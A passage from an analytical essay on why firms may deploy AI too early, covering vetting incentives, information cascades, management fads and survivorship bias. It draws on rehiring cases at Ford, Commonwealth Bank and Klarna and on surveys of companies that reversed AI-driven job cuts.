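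Ahuja also had the models check their own answers. This took nearly twice as long as the version with citations and confidence, and more than twice as long as the plain one. The share sent for human review fell only to 44%, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups. Accuracy did not detectably improve. On summaries of real financial filings, the models' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a small study by one independent researcher, mostly with artificial documents, but it suggests that verification can take less effort without AI replacing the human checker.

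The premise that machines cannot make checking easier is therefore too strong. They already make it easier to check a proof, a program with good tests or a field copied from a form. The premise is more plausible for advice like the opinion on the policy exclusion, where a mistake may take years to show and several models may make the same one. Even there, the firm's reason to skip checks depends on how much of the harm it bears, and easier checking would not change that share.

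### Why staff may not check

Firms that would suffer the full consequences of an error still rely on employees to look for it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task, use AI and check the result, or use AI without checking the result. Checking takes effort, and a worker who finds a mistake must redo the task. In the model, a small improvement in the AI can make the worker switch abruptly from careful checking to none. A manager who saw staff checking carefully before an AI upgrade therefore cannot assume they still do.

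The manager could threaten to dismiss anyone who lets a bad system through, but Tenev's model shows how this threat can fail when many people use the same system. In the model, a new technology is good with probability *π* and bad otherwise. A good technology raises a worker's output from 1 to 1 + *g*, while a bad one reduces every user's output to zero. Before deciding whether to use the technology, workers can investigate it at a cost *c*, but their finding is wrong with probability *ε*.

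Vetting prevents some disasters, but it also leads workers to reject a good technology now and then. It is worth its cost if

*c* < (1 − *π*)(1 − *ε*) − *πεg*.

With *π* = 0.9, *ε* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, a worker who adopts without vetting produces 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 on average. One who vets and follows the answer produces 1.395. Vetting is therefore worth up to 0.045, or 4.5% of normal output.

The workers may still skip it because of how the firm pays them. They get a bonus *w* for using the technology before anyone knows whether it works, and if they vet it and get a bad answer, they lose the bonus. The manager cannot see who vetted, only whose work failed, and can punish people only by replacing them. If keeping the job is worth *v* to a worker and the manager dismisses a share *γ* of those who fail, the worker will vet only if

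(1 − *π*)(1 − *ε*)*γv* ≥ *c* + [1 − *π*(1 − *ε*) − (1 − *π*)*ε*]*w*.

With the same numbers, this becomes 0.09*γv* ≥ *c* + 0.18*w*. Suppose vetting costs 0.02, the bonus is 0.1 and the job is worth 1. The manager then has to dismiss at least 42% of those whose work fails. That means dismissing about four people if ten use the technology, but more than 400 if 1,000 use it, and the firm will soon run out of qualified replacements nearby. Above a certain number of users, the threat does the manager more harm than good. Everyone can then safely skip vetting, so making a useful technology available to more people can lower expected output.

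Even workers who discover that the technology is flawed will keep using it, because they get the bonus and don't have to fear for their jobs. Tenev's historical example is a formula that banks used to price bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In interviews, MacKenzie and Spears found widespread dissatisfaction with this type of formula as early as 2006, but banks kept using it. Traders who preferred other methods had trouble persuading their risk departments to accept them. The crisis had many causes, and Tenev does not claim the model explains all of it.

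The explanation also has a weakness. Workers who vet will fail together only when the technology is bad and the answer is wrong, which happens 1% of the time, so the manager will rarely have to carry out the threat. With the values above, the threat is worth making unless replacing a worker costs, on average, about 11 times what that worker normally produces in the period. Hardly any clerk is that expensive to replace if the period is a year, but the figure is more plausible if it is a month, at least when a firm needs hundreds of people at once. Tenev also assumes that the manager can commit to the threat in advance. Real employees may doubt that any firm would dismiss 400 people after a failure, when doing so would no longer prevent it.

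Tenev acknowledges that the model also leaves out an easy solution: one person could vet the technology and tell everyone else before they decide. Firms often do this when they buy a system centrally, and the insurer has to pay for its 600-claim test only once, however many clerks it employs. The model therefore fits best where employees pick up AI tools on their own, or where the executives who choose a system get their bonuses before its errors appear.

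Tenev also suggests that firms could pay people for results instead of for adopting the technology, and take bonuses back if a system fails later. They could also announce that they will always dismiss the most senior person in any group that fails. That person will then vet the system, which puts the next most senior person at risk, and so on. Replacing bonuses with fixed salaries could make things worse, because staff would have even less to lose from a failure.

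### Naive and rational buyers

Of these explanations, only the optimizer's curse depends on buyers being naive. A rational buyer expects the best of ten claims to be inflated and discounts it. If the buyer cannot tell how many tests each vendor ran, it will discount every vendor's claim, even an honest vendor's claim based on a single test. This brings back Akerlof's problem of too little trade.

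When others bear part of the harm, buyers over-deploy even if they are fully rational and well informed, as in the example where the insurer knew that its system made errors on 6% of claims. The manager and workers in Tenev's model are also fully rational, yet the firm forgoes vetting that would have been worth its cost. Telling these buyers the true error rate would not be enough, because the insurer would still bear only $40 of each $200 error and Tenev's workers would still collect their bonuses.

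## How do unproven practices spread from firm to firm?

A firm that cannot tell whether an AI system is good enough can look at what other firms have done. A small insurer that cannot afford a trial has good reason to do this. Copying can spread a good system quickly, but it can also spread one that hardly anyone has tested. Management researchers have long documented such cases, which they call fads. Firms take up these practices quickly and later drop them, with little evidence at any stage of whether they work.

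### Following other firms' decisions

An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each firm copies earlier firms and ignores its own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational people can start a cascade after only two decisions.

Suppose several insurers decide, one after another, whether to buy the same claims system. The system is equally likely to be good or bad, and an insurer would gain as much from a good system as it would lose from a bad one. Each insurer runs a small trial that gives the right answer 60% of the time. It can see earlier insurers' decisions but not their trial results. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

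If the system is in fact bad, the first two insurers can do one of three things:

- Both buy it. The first must have had a misleading trial (40%). The second then buys if its own trial misleads it too (40%), or if its trial is right but the coin says buy (30%). The chance of all this is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%.
- Both turn it down. By the same reasoning, the chance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.
- One buys and the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. The two decisions cancel out, and the third insurer starts afresh.

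If the first two insurers both bought the system, the third will buy it even if its own trial goes badly. The first purchase shows that the first insurer's trial went well, which offsets the third insurer's bad trial. The second purchase is weak evidence that the system is good, leaving a 53% chance that it is. The fourth insurer knows that the third would have bought either way, so it learns nothing from that purchase and also buys regardless of its own trial. If the system is bad, the industry therefore ends up buying it with a probability of 28/(28 + 48), or about 37%.

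In this model, the industry turns down a good system 37% of the time, so cascades cause too little automation as often as too much. Cascades also start quickly, with a less than 0.1% chance that ten insurers will decide without starting one.

| How often a trial is right | One insurer alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | Eleven insurers sharing their results are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
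| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

A firm that sees only what other firms buy chooses slightly better than it would alone, but it chooses much better when those firms share their results. If fifty firms have bought a product, perhaps only the first two acted on their own results and the rest copied them, so fifty purchases may not mean fifty successful trials.

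For the same reason, a cascade is easy to break. If somebody publishes one more trial that went badly, even one no more accurate than the others, the next insurer will go back to relying on its own trial, no matter how many others have already bought. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions can end as suddenly as they begin.

The order of decisions matters too. If a large insurer with a 90% accurate trial decides first, small insurers with 60% accurate trials should follow it at once, and they will be wrong only 10% of the time. Copying the large insurer is then an easy way to benefit from its test, provided it handles similar claims and actually ran one.

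Firms in a cascade make reasonable use of the evidence they have, so buying a bad system counts as premature automation only if they could have got better evidence with reasonable effort or expense. Sometimes they could have, for instance by calling an earlier buyer and asking how its trial went.

### Looking up to date

Firms may also copy a practice because it makes them look well run. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that firms facing uncertainty adopt practices common among their peers to gain legitimacy, whether or not those practices are profitable.

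*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) explains why the practices keep changing. Investors, employees and others expect managers to use efficient methods, but often nobody can tell which methods are efficient. Managers then have to look rational, which they can do by using techniques that people believe in. People also expect progress, so no technique can stay at the forefront for long. Abrahamson defines a management fashion as a passing collective belief that a certain technique is at the forefront.

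Consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools supply these beliefs. They sense what managers want, pick techniques that might satisfy it, make a case for them and promote them. They compete to do this first, because a consultant who recommends last year's technique looks out of date. But Abrahamson doesn't think they can impose any fashion they like, because managers also look for techniques that might solve real problems, such as new competitors.

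One example is quality circles, in which workers meet to discuss how to improve a product. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting them between 1980 and 1982, and one estimate put the share among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, at 90%. A later survey found that over 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987. The number of articles about them rose and fell in much the same way, peaking around 1983.

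Advice about a management practice may be worst when the practice is most fashionable. David and Strang (2006), in *When fashion is fleeting*, studied consultants who offered total quality management, which usually combined quality control with teamwork and more say for workers. During the boom, these consultants tended to be generalists with little connection to the technical side of the practice, but afterwards more of them were specialists in quality control.

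A simulation by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour (2015), in *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, suggests how this could keep new fashions replacing old ones. In it, firms and consultants copy their most successful peers, and nobody sets out to create a fashion. Poor consultants crowd into a booming market and worsen the popular technique's results. Good consultants leave for a less crowded technique, which can become the next fashion. Real markets may be less orderly. Abrahamson and Michigan report in *The interrelation between supply and demand* that some studies have found that the supply and use of fashionable techniques rise and fall together, but others have not.

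### What fashion did for 100 large companies

If firms adopt fashionable techniques to look good, the techniques should improve their reputations even when profits don't rise. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) tested this on 100 of the largest American industrial companies, from 25 industries. It covered three popular ideas of the early 1990s: quality programmes, work teams and "empowerment", which meant giving employees more say.

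They measured each company's connection with these ideas in three ways:

- Exposure was the number of press articles linking the company with the ideas, relative to its size.
- Focus was the share of all articles about the company that mentioned them. A company could less easily raise this through publicity, since other news about it would lower the share.
- Implementation was whether the company had seriously introduced total quality management. For this they used a list that George Easton and Sherry Jarrell had compiled from interviews with managers for a 1998 study. It included 36 of the 100 companies.

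Firms can talk about a practice without fully adopting it. Easton and Jarrell interviewed managers at 176 firms that seemed to have quality programmes, and judged the efforts at 53 inadequate.

Staw and Epstein found no lasting connection with economic performance, which they measured by returns on assets, equity and sales. Companies with a higher focus in 1994 had somewhat lower returns in 1995. Over three to five years, allowing for earlier returns, neither the press measures nor implementation predicted performance.

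Companies linked with the popular ideas did gain in reputation. Each year *Fortune* magazine asks executives, directors and financial analysts to rate companies. These raters came to admire the linked companies more and thought them more innovative and better managed, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for size and financial performance. Companies that had implemented total quality management gained about 0.35 points more than the others between 1991 and 1995, when the average score was 6.7. Press coverage and implementation each improved a company's reputation independently. Ratings of more concrete financial matters, such as the use of assets, did not improve.

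Chief executives of these companies also received higher salaries and bonuses, although the companies' returns had little effect on pay. The link between press coverage and pay remained when Staw and Epstein controlled for reputation, so the boards did not seem to be paying for the better reputation. Long-term pay, which companies usually tie to performance, did not rise.

These are correlations, so other explanations are possible. An energetic new chief executive might launch a quality programme, impress analysts and negotiate a raise, without the programme causing either. Measuring the programmes years before the outcomes makes reverse causation less likely but does not rule out a common cause. Some of the evidence is also weak. The raw correlations between press coverage and pay were only about 0.15, and the tests of changes in reputation were one-tailed, which makes it easier to call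 a result significant.

The study also does not show that the programmes were worthless. Its estimate of how total quality management affected performance is too imprecise to rule out a gain of half a standard deviation. Staw and Epstein also controlled for industry performance, so their results would not show a gain shared by a whole industry. They acknowledge that results for single plants, or for defects and customer satisfaction, might have been better.

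The study also does not show whether executives adopted the ideas to gain pay and prestige. But it suggests that they could gain both without raising profits, much as the workers in Tenev's model receive a bonus for adopting a technology before anyone knows whether it works.

### Copying the winners

A firm that cares only about profit may still adopt a worthless practice if it copies whoever is doing best. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) simulates firms that imitate their most successful peers when they think they are failing. In the simulation, this imitation produces waves of adoption even when the innovations are worthless.

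A much cruder version shows how that can happen. Suppose 10 of 100 insurers use a worthless system, and profits depend only on luck. Each year, the 50 least profitable insurers copy whatever the most profitable one does. There is a 10% chance that the most profitable insurer uses the system. If it does, the number of users rises to about 55, made up of the 50 imitators and about five earlier users in the more profitable half. The next year, there is a 55% chance that the most profitable insurer is a user, which would raise the number to about 78. Otherwise, it falls to about 28. The system gains no users on average, but the number of users can rise and fall sharply from year to year.

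Strang and Macy found that cycles of adoption and abandonment were most robust when innovations had modest benefits. This is plausible because a slightly useful practice is more common among successful firms but still disappoints many of the firms that copy it. Evidence that a practice works a little therefore doesn't rule out that it's a fad.

*In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) examined reports by managers on benchmarking teams, which study other firms' practices. These managers looked for solutions to problems and relied heavily on success stories, as the first model assumed, but they also paid close attention to prestigious firms. In the paper's simulations, firms as a group benefited when they copied a prestigious elite, but a wider range of innovations went through faddish cycles.

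What firms copy from the winners also matters. Posen, Yi and Lee (2019), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, compared two rules in a simulation. Under one, a firm adopts practices that are common among better-performing firms. Under the other, it copies some of the practices of the single best firm it can see. If the same practices suit every firm, copying common ones works less well, because a bad practice that happens to be common among leading firms spreads further. If different groups of firms need different practices, copying the best firm is riskier because it may belong to another group, as when a travel insurer copies the most profitable life insurer.

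### Failures nobody hears about

Firms that learn from other firms mostly see the ones that survived, because failed firms disappear and books and the business press prefer to cover successes. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell shows that this can make risky practices look good even when they don't help the average firm.

Denrell also argues that among survivors, uninformed practices can look better than informed ones. For example, suppose many insurers face the travel insurer's choice between going live at once and running a $40,000 trial first, and only those that make money in the first year talk about it.

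| | If the system is good (70%) | If it is bad (30%) | Average of all insurers | Average of those that talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went live without a trial | +$350,000 | −$450,000 | +$110,000 | +$350,000 |
| Ran a trial first | +$310,000 | −$40,000 | +$205,000 | +$310,000 |

A trial is worth $95,000 on average, but to somebody who hears only success stories it looks like a waste of $40,000. The early adopters whose results Shift Technology reports may be typical of its customers, but the insurer can't tell whether the company left out others with worse results.

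Better records of failure would not remove the problem entirely. Krakovsky (2004), in an article about this research, reports Denrell's view that people describe the same behavior differently depending on how it turned out. They call a bold decision visionary if it succeeds and reckless if it fails. Denrell also recalls a talk that praised serial entrepreneurs for persisting and winning over sceptics. He remembers thinking that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

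### Fads that did some good

A practice can be both fashionable and useful. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, points out that the processes that spread efficient innovations may coexist with those that spread inefficient ones. Total quality management is an example. Staw and Epstein cite a 1999 book by Robert Cole, who concluded that, despite some exaggerated claims, total quality management had clearly helped improve American products. The quality gap between American and Japanese goods had narrowed, and so had the differences among American makers of cars and computer chips.

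Cole's conclusion is compatible with Staw and Epstein's results. If every carmaker improves, customers get better cars, but no carmaker necessarily earns more than its rivals. AI could work the same way for insurers. If competition led them to pass most of the savings on to policyholders, a study comparing insurers' profits would miss the benefit.

Firms may also abandon practices that would have worked. *A Simulation-Based Approach to Understanding the Dynamics of Innovation Implementation* argues that many innovations disappointed firms for reasons other than a lack of merit, and models how people inside an organisation become committed to using a new practice. Most large companies dropped quality circles within a few years, but this is weak evidence that quality circles don't work, because some companies may never have used them properly.

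### Is AI adoption a bandwagon?

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulates 1,000 firms deciding whether to adopt a digital technology. Each firm watches a few others and adopts when enough of them have, on average about 70%. Under one rule, it counts all the firms it watches, and under the other, only those doing better than itself.

When 1% of firms used the technology at the start and firms copied the crowd, about 1% were still using it at the end. When firms copied the winners instead, adoption typically reached 90%, and the technology took off in 99% of runs. In a variant with fewer starting firms, it took off in 86% of runs if those firms were the best-connected ones, but in only 16% if they were clustered together.

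Crowd-copying fails partly because, when only one firm in a hundred has adopted a practice, hardly any firm sees enough adopters to follow. The result is weak evidence about whether firms would follow the crowd once half of them had adopted.

The technology in this model is also extremely good. Adopters grow by an average of 150% per period and other firms by 15%. When Almirall and colleagues reduced this tenfold advantage to twofold and made returns less variable, the technology took off in only 8% of runs. This seems to conflict with Strang and Macy's finding that worthless innovations can spread. The results may differ because the firms in Almirall and colleagues' model compare valuations built up over many periods, which depend less on luck than a single good year does.

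Almirall and colleagues don't fit their model to real firms or present the tenfold advantage as an estimate. To motivate that figure, they note that digital entrants often aim to grow 40% to nearly 200% a year, while large established companies grow 10% to 15%. But many firms miss their targets, and Denrell's argument applies to those that fail and disappear. The measured gains for an ordinary firm buying AI are much smaller. In METR's second experiment, the estimated time saving for experienced programmers was 18%, though METR thinks the true figure is higher.

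It is hard to establish whether executives buy AI to look modern. In the Gartner survey of large companies, those that had piloted AI or autonomous technology cut jobs whether or not the technology was producing returns. They may have wanted to please investors or their boards, but they may also have expected returns later or wanted to cut the jobs anyway. Asking executives might not help much, since few would admit to following a fashion. A better test would repeat Staw and Epstein's study with AI, counting the articles that link each company with AI and checking whether returns, reputation and the chief executive's pay rose afterwards.

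Unlike quality circles, AI is a product that vendors keep improving. A system that failed a trial last year may pass this year, so firms that copy others' earlier rejections can miss a product that has become good enough. Each new version also gives firms a reason to test again, which could break a cascade of adoption or of rejection. News of success or failure also travels differently now. Abrahamson and Piazza (2020) observe in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age* that the internet and social media have radically changed how managers find new practices and how those practices spread.

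Researchers have also measured real gains from AI on many tasks, so firms that copy each other often copy something that works. They can still go wrong, because a firm that sees a rival using AI may not see how the rival checks the results. Suppose a rival of the travel insurer runs a system with a 6% error rate and has a clerk review every decision. Its total cost is $6.50 a claim, compared with $8.00 for clerks alone, and it announces that AI now handles all its claims. If the travel insurer buys the same system but leaves out the review, its cost will be $12.50 a claim.

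## How often have firms automated too early?

Nobody has counted the firms that automated too early. To show that a firm did so and lost by it, we would need to know that its system made too many errors to beat the people it replaced, and that the evidence the firm had, or could reasonably have obtained, did not justify automating. Companies rarely publish either fact, though they sometimes announce that they have reversed a decision to automate.

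A firm's decision to reverse automation is weak evidence that it automated too early. Suppose 100 small insurers each handle 2,000 claims a year. A trial would cost each insurer more than it is worth, so they sensibly go live without one, and about 30 get the system with a 6% error rate. If those 30 notice and go back to clerks, the reversal rate is 30%, although nobody automated prematurely. Now suppose 100 large insurers each skip a $40,000 trial that is worth $135,000 to them. All 100 automated prematurely, but again only about 30 have a reason to reverse. If most of the errors are wrongful payments, which customers don't report, even fewer will reverse.

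The cases below therefore matter less for the reversals than for what the companies said about their reasons.

### Ford's engineers

In June 2026 the carmaker Ford told reporters that it had brought in veteran engineers because its automated quality systems were not good enough. Bradley (2026) reported in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* that Ford had fired many engineers in favor of AI and rehired them when quality fell. Ford's statements don't support this account.

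According to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, Ford hired 350 engineers over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. Ford talked about the hiring in June 2026, but it happened earlier. In an article on its own website, Ford (2026) puts the number at roughly 300. In a statement printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company says it added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of them already worked at Ford. Ford does not say in any of these statements that it dismissed engineers because of AI.

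Charles Poon, a Ford vice president in charge of hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. The veterans now run compulsory design reviews and have reprogrammed the AI tools. The two executives came close to admitting that Ford automated too early, but neither said what evidence the company had at the time or how often the tools missed a fault.

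The cost of automating too early is harder to establish. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. Ford has not said how much of that it blames on AI, and carmakers can have expensive recalls without using AI.

The recovery has several possible causes too. Ford rose from tenth among mainstream brands in 2025 to first in 2026 in an annual survey by the research firm J.D. Power, which covers the first three months of ownership. Besides the engineers, Ford credits a reorganisation in 2023, new senior leaders, closer work with suppliers and automated software tests. Its biggest improvement was in infotainment, which it attributes to better software. JD Power (2026) also found that quality had improved across the industry. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America, although Galhotra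 expects recalls to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones.

Ford has kept some of its automation. Rogelberg describes a system that uses ordinary smartphones to inspect hose and electrical connections on the assembly line. It runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras, and it alerts a worker to problems so they can be corrected before the part moves on. The worker can see within seconds whether a hose is loose, so a false alarm wastes little time, but a weakness in a design may not show until thousands of customers have driven the car for years. That difference may explain why Ford kept one kind of automation largely as it was and had to rebuild the other, though Ford publishes no error rates for either.

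### Commonwealth Bank's call centre

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, 45 of them were customer service jobs that the bank planned to replace with an AI "voice bot" on its inquiries line. The bank said the bot was reducing the number of calls staff had to answer. People Matters reported the reduction as about 2,000 calls a week.

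The Finance Sector Union disagreed and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In *WIN*, a notice to members, the union says that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank gave in. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay in their roles, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

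The bank's forecast of its workload was wrong. The bot may have handled its 2,000 calls well while total calls rose for other reasons. But even the bank's own figure seems weak support for cutting 45 jobs. Assuming a 37.5-hour week, 2,000 calls would fill 45 people's time only if each call took about 50 minutes. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts that it did not publish.

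This is the clearest case of a decision made on evidence that should not have persuaded anyone, because the bank could easily have checked its own call records and overtime bills. The mistake did limited damage because the bank corrected it within weeks, before it had lost most of the staff. The bank continued to adopt AI, and a year later iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that it was extending an AI agent that directs customers to the right kind of support.

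### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, had far more evidence. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the company's February 2024 press release. In its first month, an assistant built on OpenAI's technology held 2.3 million conversations and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it as highly as human agents and came back with the same problem 25% less often. The average case took under two minutes instead of 11. According to Fortune (2024), Klarna expected a gain of $40 million.

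Klarna's AI savings were about what that forecast had promised. The company's filing for its stock market listing put them at $39 million for 2024, according to The Information, which calls them "pitifully small" for a company that had talked about them so much.

In a May 2025 interview, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna's new scheme for hiring service agents had started with two people, and the company hoped it would eventually replace the few thousand who worked for its outside contractors. The new agents would therefore mostly take over from other people, not from the chatbot, although many people took his remarks as a retreat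 from AI. Siemiatkowski still expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents. *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* by March (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later in May. By the third quarter, the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025).

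So the automation largely stayed in place, and Klarna probably over-deployed it on cases where customers needed a person. We don't know how much this cost. The $39 million is a saving on handling and doesn't account for errors, just as the travel insurer would see the same drop in handling costs whether its error rate was 2% or 6%. The whole assistant would have been a mistake in 2024 only if bad answers and lost customers cost Klarna more than $39 million. This seems unlikely because Klarna went on to expand the system, but it has published nothing that would settle the question.

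Its early measurements could not settle the question either. Ratings and repeat inquiries, like the "resolutions" that Fin bills for, can make a wrong answer look like a success if the customer believes it.

### Surveys of rehiring

Surveys cover many more firms, but most come from companies with something to sell to employers. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) and Tilo (2026), in *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*, report these results and forecasts:

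| Source and its business | Basis | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half (recruitment), 2026 | Survey of 2,000 hiring managers | 29% of those who had cut a role mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one |
| Gartner (research and advice), October 2025 | Survey of 321 customer service leaders | 20% had reduced headcount because of AI |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Forecast | Half of companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027 |
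| Gartner, September 2026 | Forecast | 30% of employees laid off because of AI will need to be rehired by 2029 |
| Forrester (research and advice), late 2025 | Forecast | Half of layoffs attributed to AI will be quietly reversed |

Only Robert Half measured rehiring. The other rehiring figures are predictions, and nobody can check the 2029 one yet.

TechSpot presents Robert Half's 29% rehiring figure as a share of all the companies surveyed, but Information Age makes clear that it applies to American and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role primarily because of AI. Neither article says how many of the 2,000 respondents had done so. If 400 had, then 116 rehired, or about 6% of everyone surveyed.

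Only some of the managers' reasons concern reliability. About 40% said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, 38% had underestimated the need for human quality control, and 35% found the productivity gains disappointing. The second reason is the closest to over-deployment, because a firm that needs more checking than it planned has overrated its system. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in publicising a return to hiring. The figure may still be right, but other researchers should repeat the survey before anyone relies on it.

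Gartner's figures suggest that reversals will be less common across all firms than among those that cut jobs. If 20% of customer service departments have cut staff because of AI and half of those rehire, one department in ten will reverse its cuts. Gartner found earlier that 80% of large companies piloting AI or autonomous technology had cut jobs. Both findings can be true, because those companies may have cut jobs outside customer service or for reasons other than AI.

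Surveys of managers and of workers would give different rates even if everyone answered truthfully. If ten managers each cut ten jobs because of AI, three of them might later refill two jobs each, with half of the new hires being people who had lost their jobs in the cuts. In that case, 30% of the managers would report refilling jobs, but only 3% of the workers who lost jobs would report being rehired.

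- If a survey asks the managers, 30% have rehired.
- If it counts jobs, 6% have come back.
- If it asks the 100 people who lost their jobs, 3% got them back.

Survey results also depend on who is available to answer. A survey of current employees includes people who left and came back but misses those who never returned. Employees may blame AI for cuts that their managers made for other reasons, and managers may be slow to admit a mistake or may have left because of it. Forrester also expects most companies to refill jobs with cheaper workers abroad, which a manager might report as rehiring but the person who lost the job would not.

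Personnel records avoid some of these problems. TechSpot mentions data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies that showed a steady rise in rehiring by late 2025. But such records don't show whether a company rehired someone because an AI system failed.

Regret is also distinct from system failure and from rehiring. A manager may regret how a layoff was handled even though the system works, or may rehire without regret after an experiment that was worth trying.

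### Effects on profits

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026, so most have had little chance to automate too early. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

Many firms that use AI see no effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. AI did not necessarily fail at the other 63%. If the travel insurer earned $50 million a year, a system that saved it $350,000 would add 0.7% to its profit, and its managers might reasonably report no effect. Some of these firms may have bought AI only to help employees write emails. A firm that loses money on bad automation might be among the 37%, if it counted a loss as an effect.

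Rogelberg mentions a much gloomier figure from a contested 2025 MIT study, in which only 5% of companies saw a meaningful return from their generative AI pilots. A pilot with no return may still have been useful if it stopped the company from buying a system that didn't work.

Firms that have adopted AI are using much more of it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to large organisations. The amount of text it produced for these customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025. The researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, but they had access to actual usage data, which few outsiders have.

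The growth in use suggests that most of these firms were not badly disappointed, but a few heavy users could account for much of the growth, and a firm that over-deploys AI also uses more of it. Nearly all of the text came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than from agents working on their own. Employees read most such answers before acting on them, so the study covers the kind of use where premature automation is least likely.

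Studies of how firms fare after adopting AI give mixed results. Chatterji and colleagues cite research that connects investment in AI with faster growth, more new products and higher market value. They also found that American public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than others and spent more on research. Such firms might have grown faster anyway, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate. Chen and Stratton partly avoided this problem by following firms over time, and the productivity gains they found among programmers did not carry through to the firms' output. None of this research measures error rates, so it cannot show how many firms were below the break-even point.

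### Other reasons for cuts and reversals

Companies sometimes blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. Tilo cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that by early September 2026, employers had attributed 116,175 American job cuts announced that year to AI. Executives may prefer to blame AI rather than falling sales because it makes the company look modern. The Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of using AI as a cover for cutting costs.

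Klarna shows how hard it is to separate AI from other causes of a shrinking headcount. The company reports that its headcount fell by 49% between late 2022 and late 2025 while its revenue grew by 104%, and credits AI. According to Computer Weekly, Klarna shrank because it did not replace people who left. But investors had cut its valuation from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in 2022, so it had to save money with or without AI. It also moved more work to outside contractors, which reduces headcount without any automation.

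A survey may record an AI failure that never happened if a firm cuts jobs to save money, attributes the cuts to AI, and hires again when business improves. It may also miss a real failure if a firm hires because its AI system disappointed but says the reason is growth.

Firms may also be slow to reorganise. Chatterji and colleagues point to a long line of research on technologies with many uses, which finds that firms benefit fully only after they experiment, retrain people and change how they work. Until then, even a perfectly reliable system can bring disappointing returns. If an insurer's AI settles a claim in a minute but someone takes a week to sign off the payment, the customer notices no difference, and a more accurate AI would not help. Ford's account partly fits this explanation, since the company kept its AI tools but changed who trained them and who reviewed the designs.

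Finally, some failures involved systems that are now out of date. If Ford began hiring veterans in about 2023, the tools that had disappointed it were older than today's leading models. Klarna's assistant went from doing the work of 700 agents to that of 853 in less than two years. Managers who answered a survey in 2026 may have been describing cuts they made in 2024 or 2025. A firm considering the same step now should therefore give these failures less weight, although later progress does not excuse the earlier decisions.

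### How common it is, and whether hidden quality was the cause

Some firms do automate too early, including Commonwealth Bank and probably Ford. The best available figure for how often firms reverse such decisions comes from Robert Half's survey, in which 29% of managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later reversed the cut. The true rate of premature automation could be well above or below that. Some of the 29% made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, while some of the other 71% may have been careless but lucky, or may not have noticed their losses. Most businesses do not use AI at all, and only a fifth of the customer service leaders in Gartner's survey had cut staff because of it, so probably only a small minority of all firms have replaced employees too early. Over-deployment without job cuts, such as dropping a worthwhile review, could be much more common, but no survey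 described here measures it.

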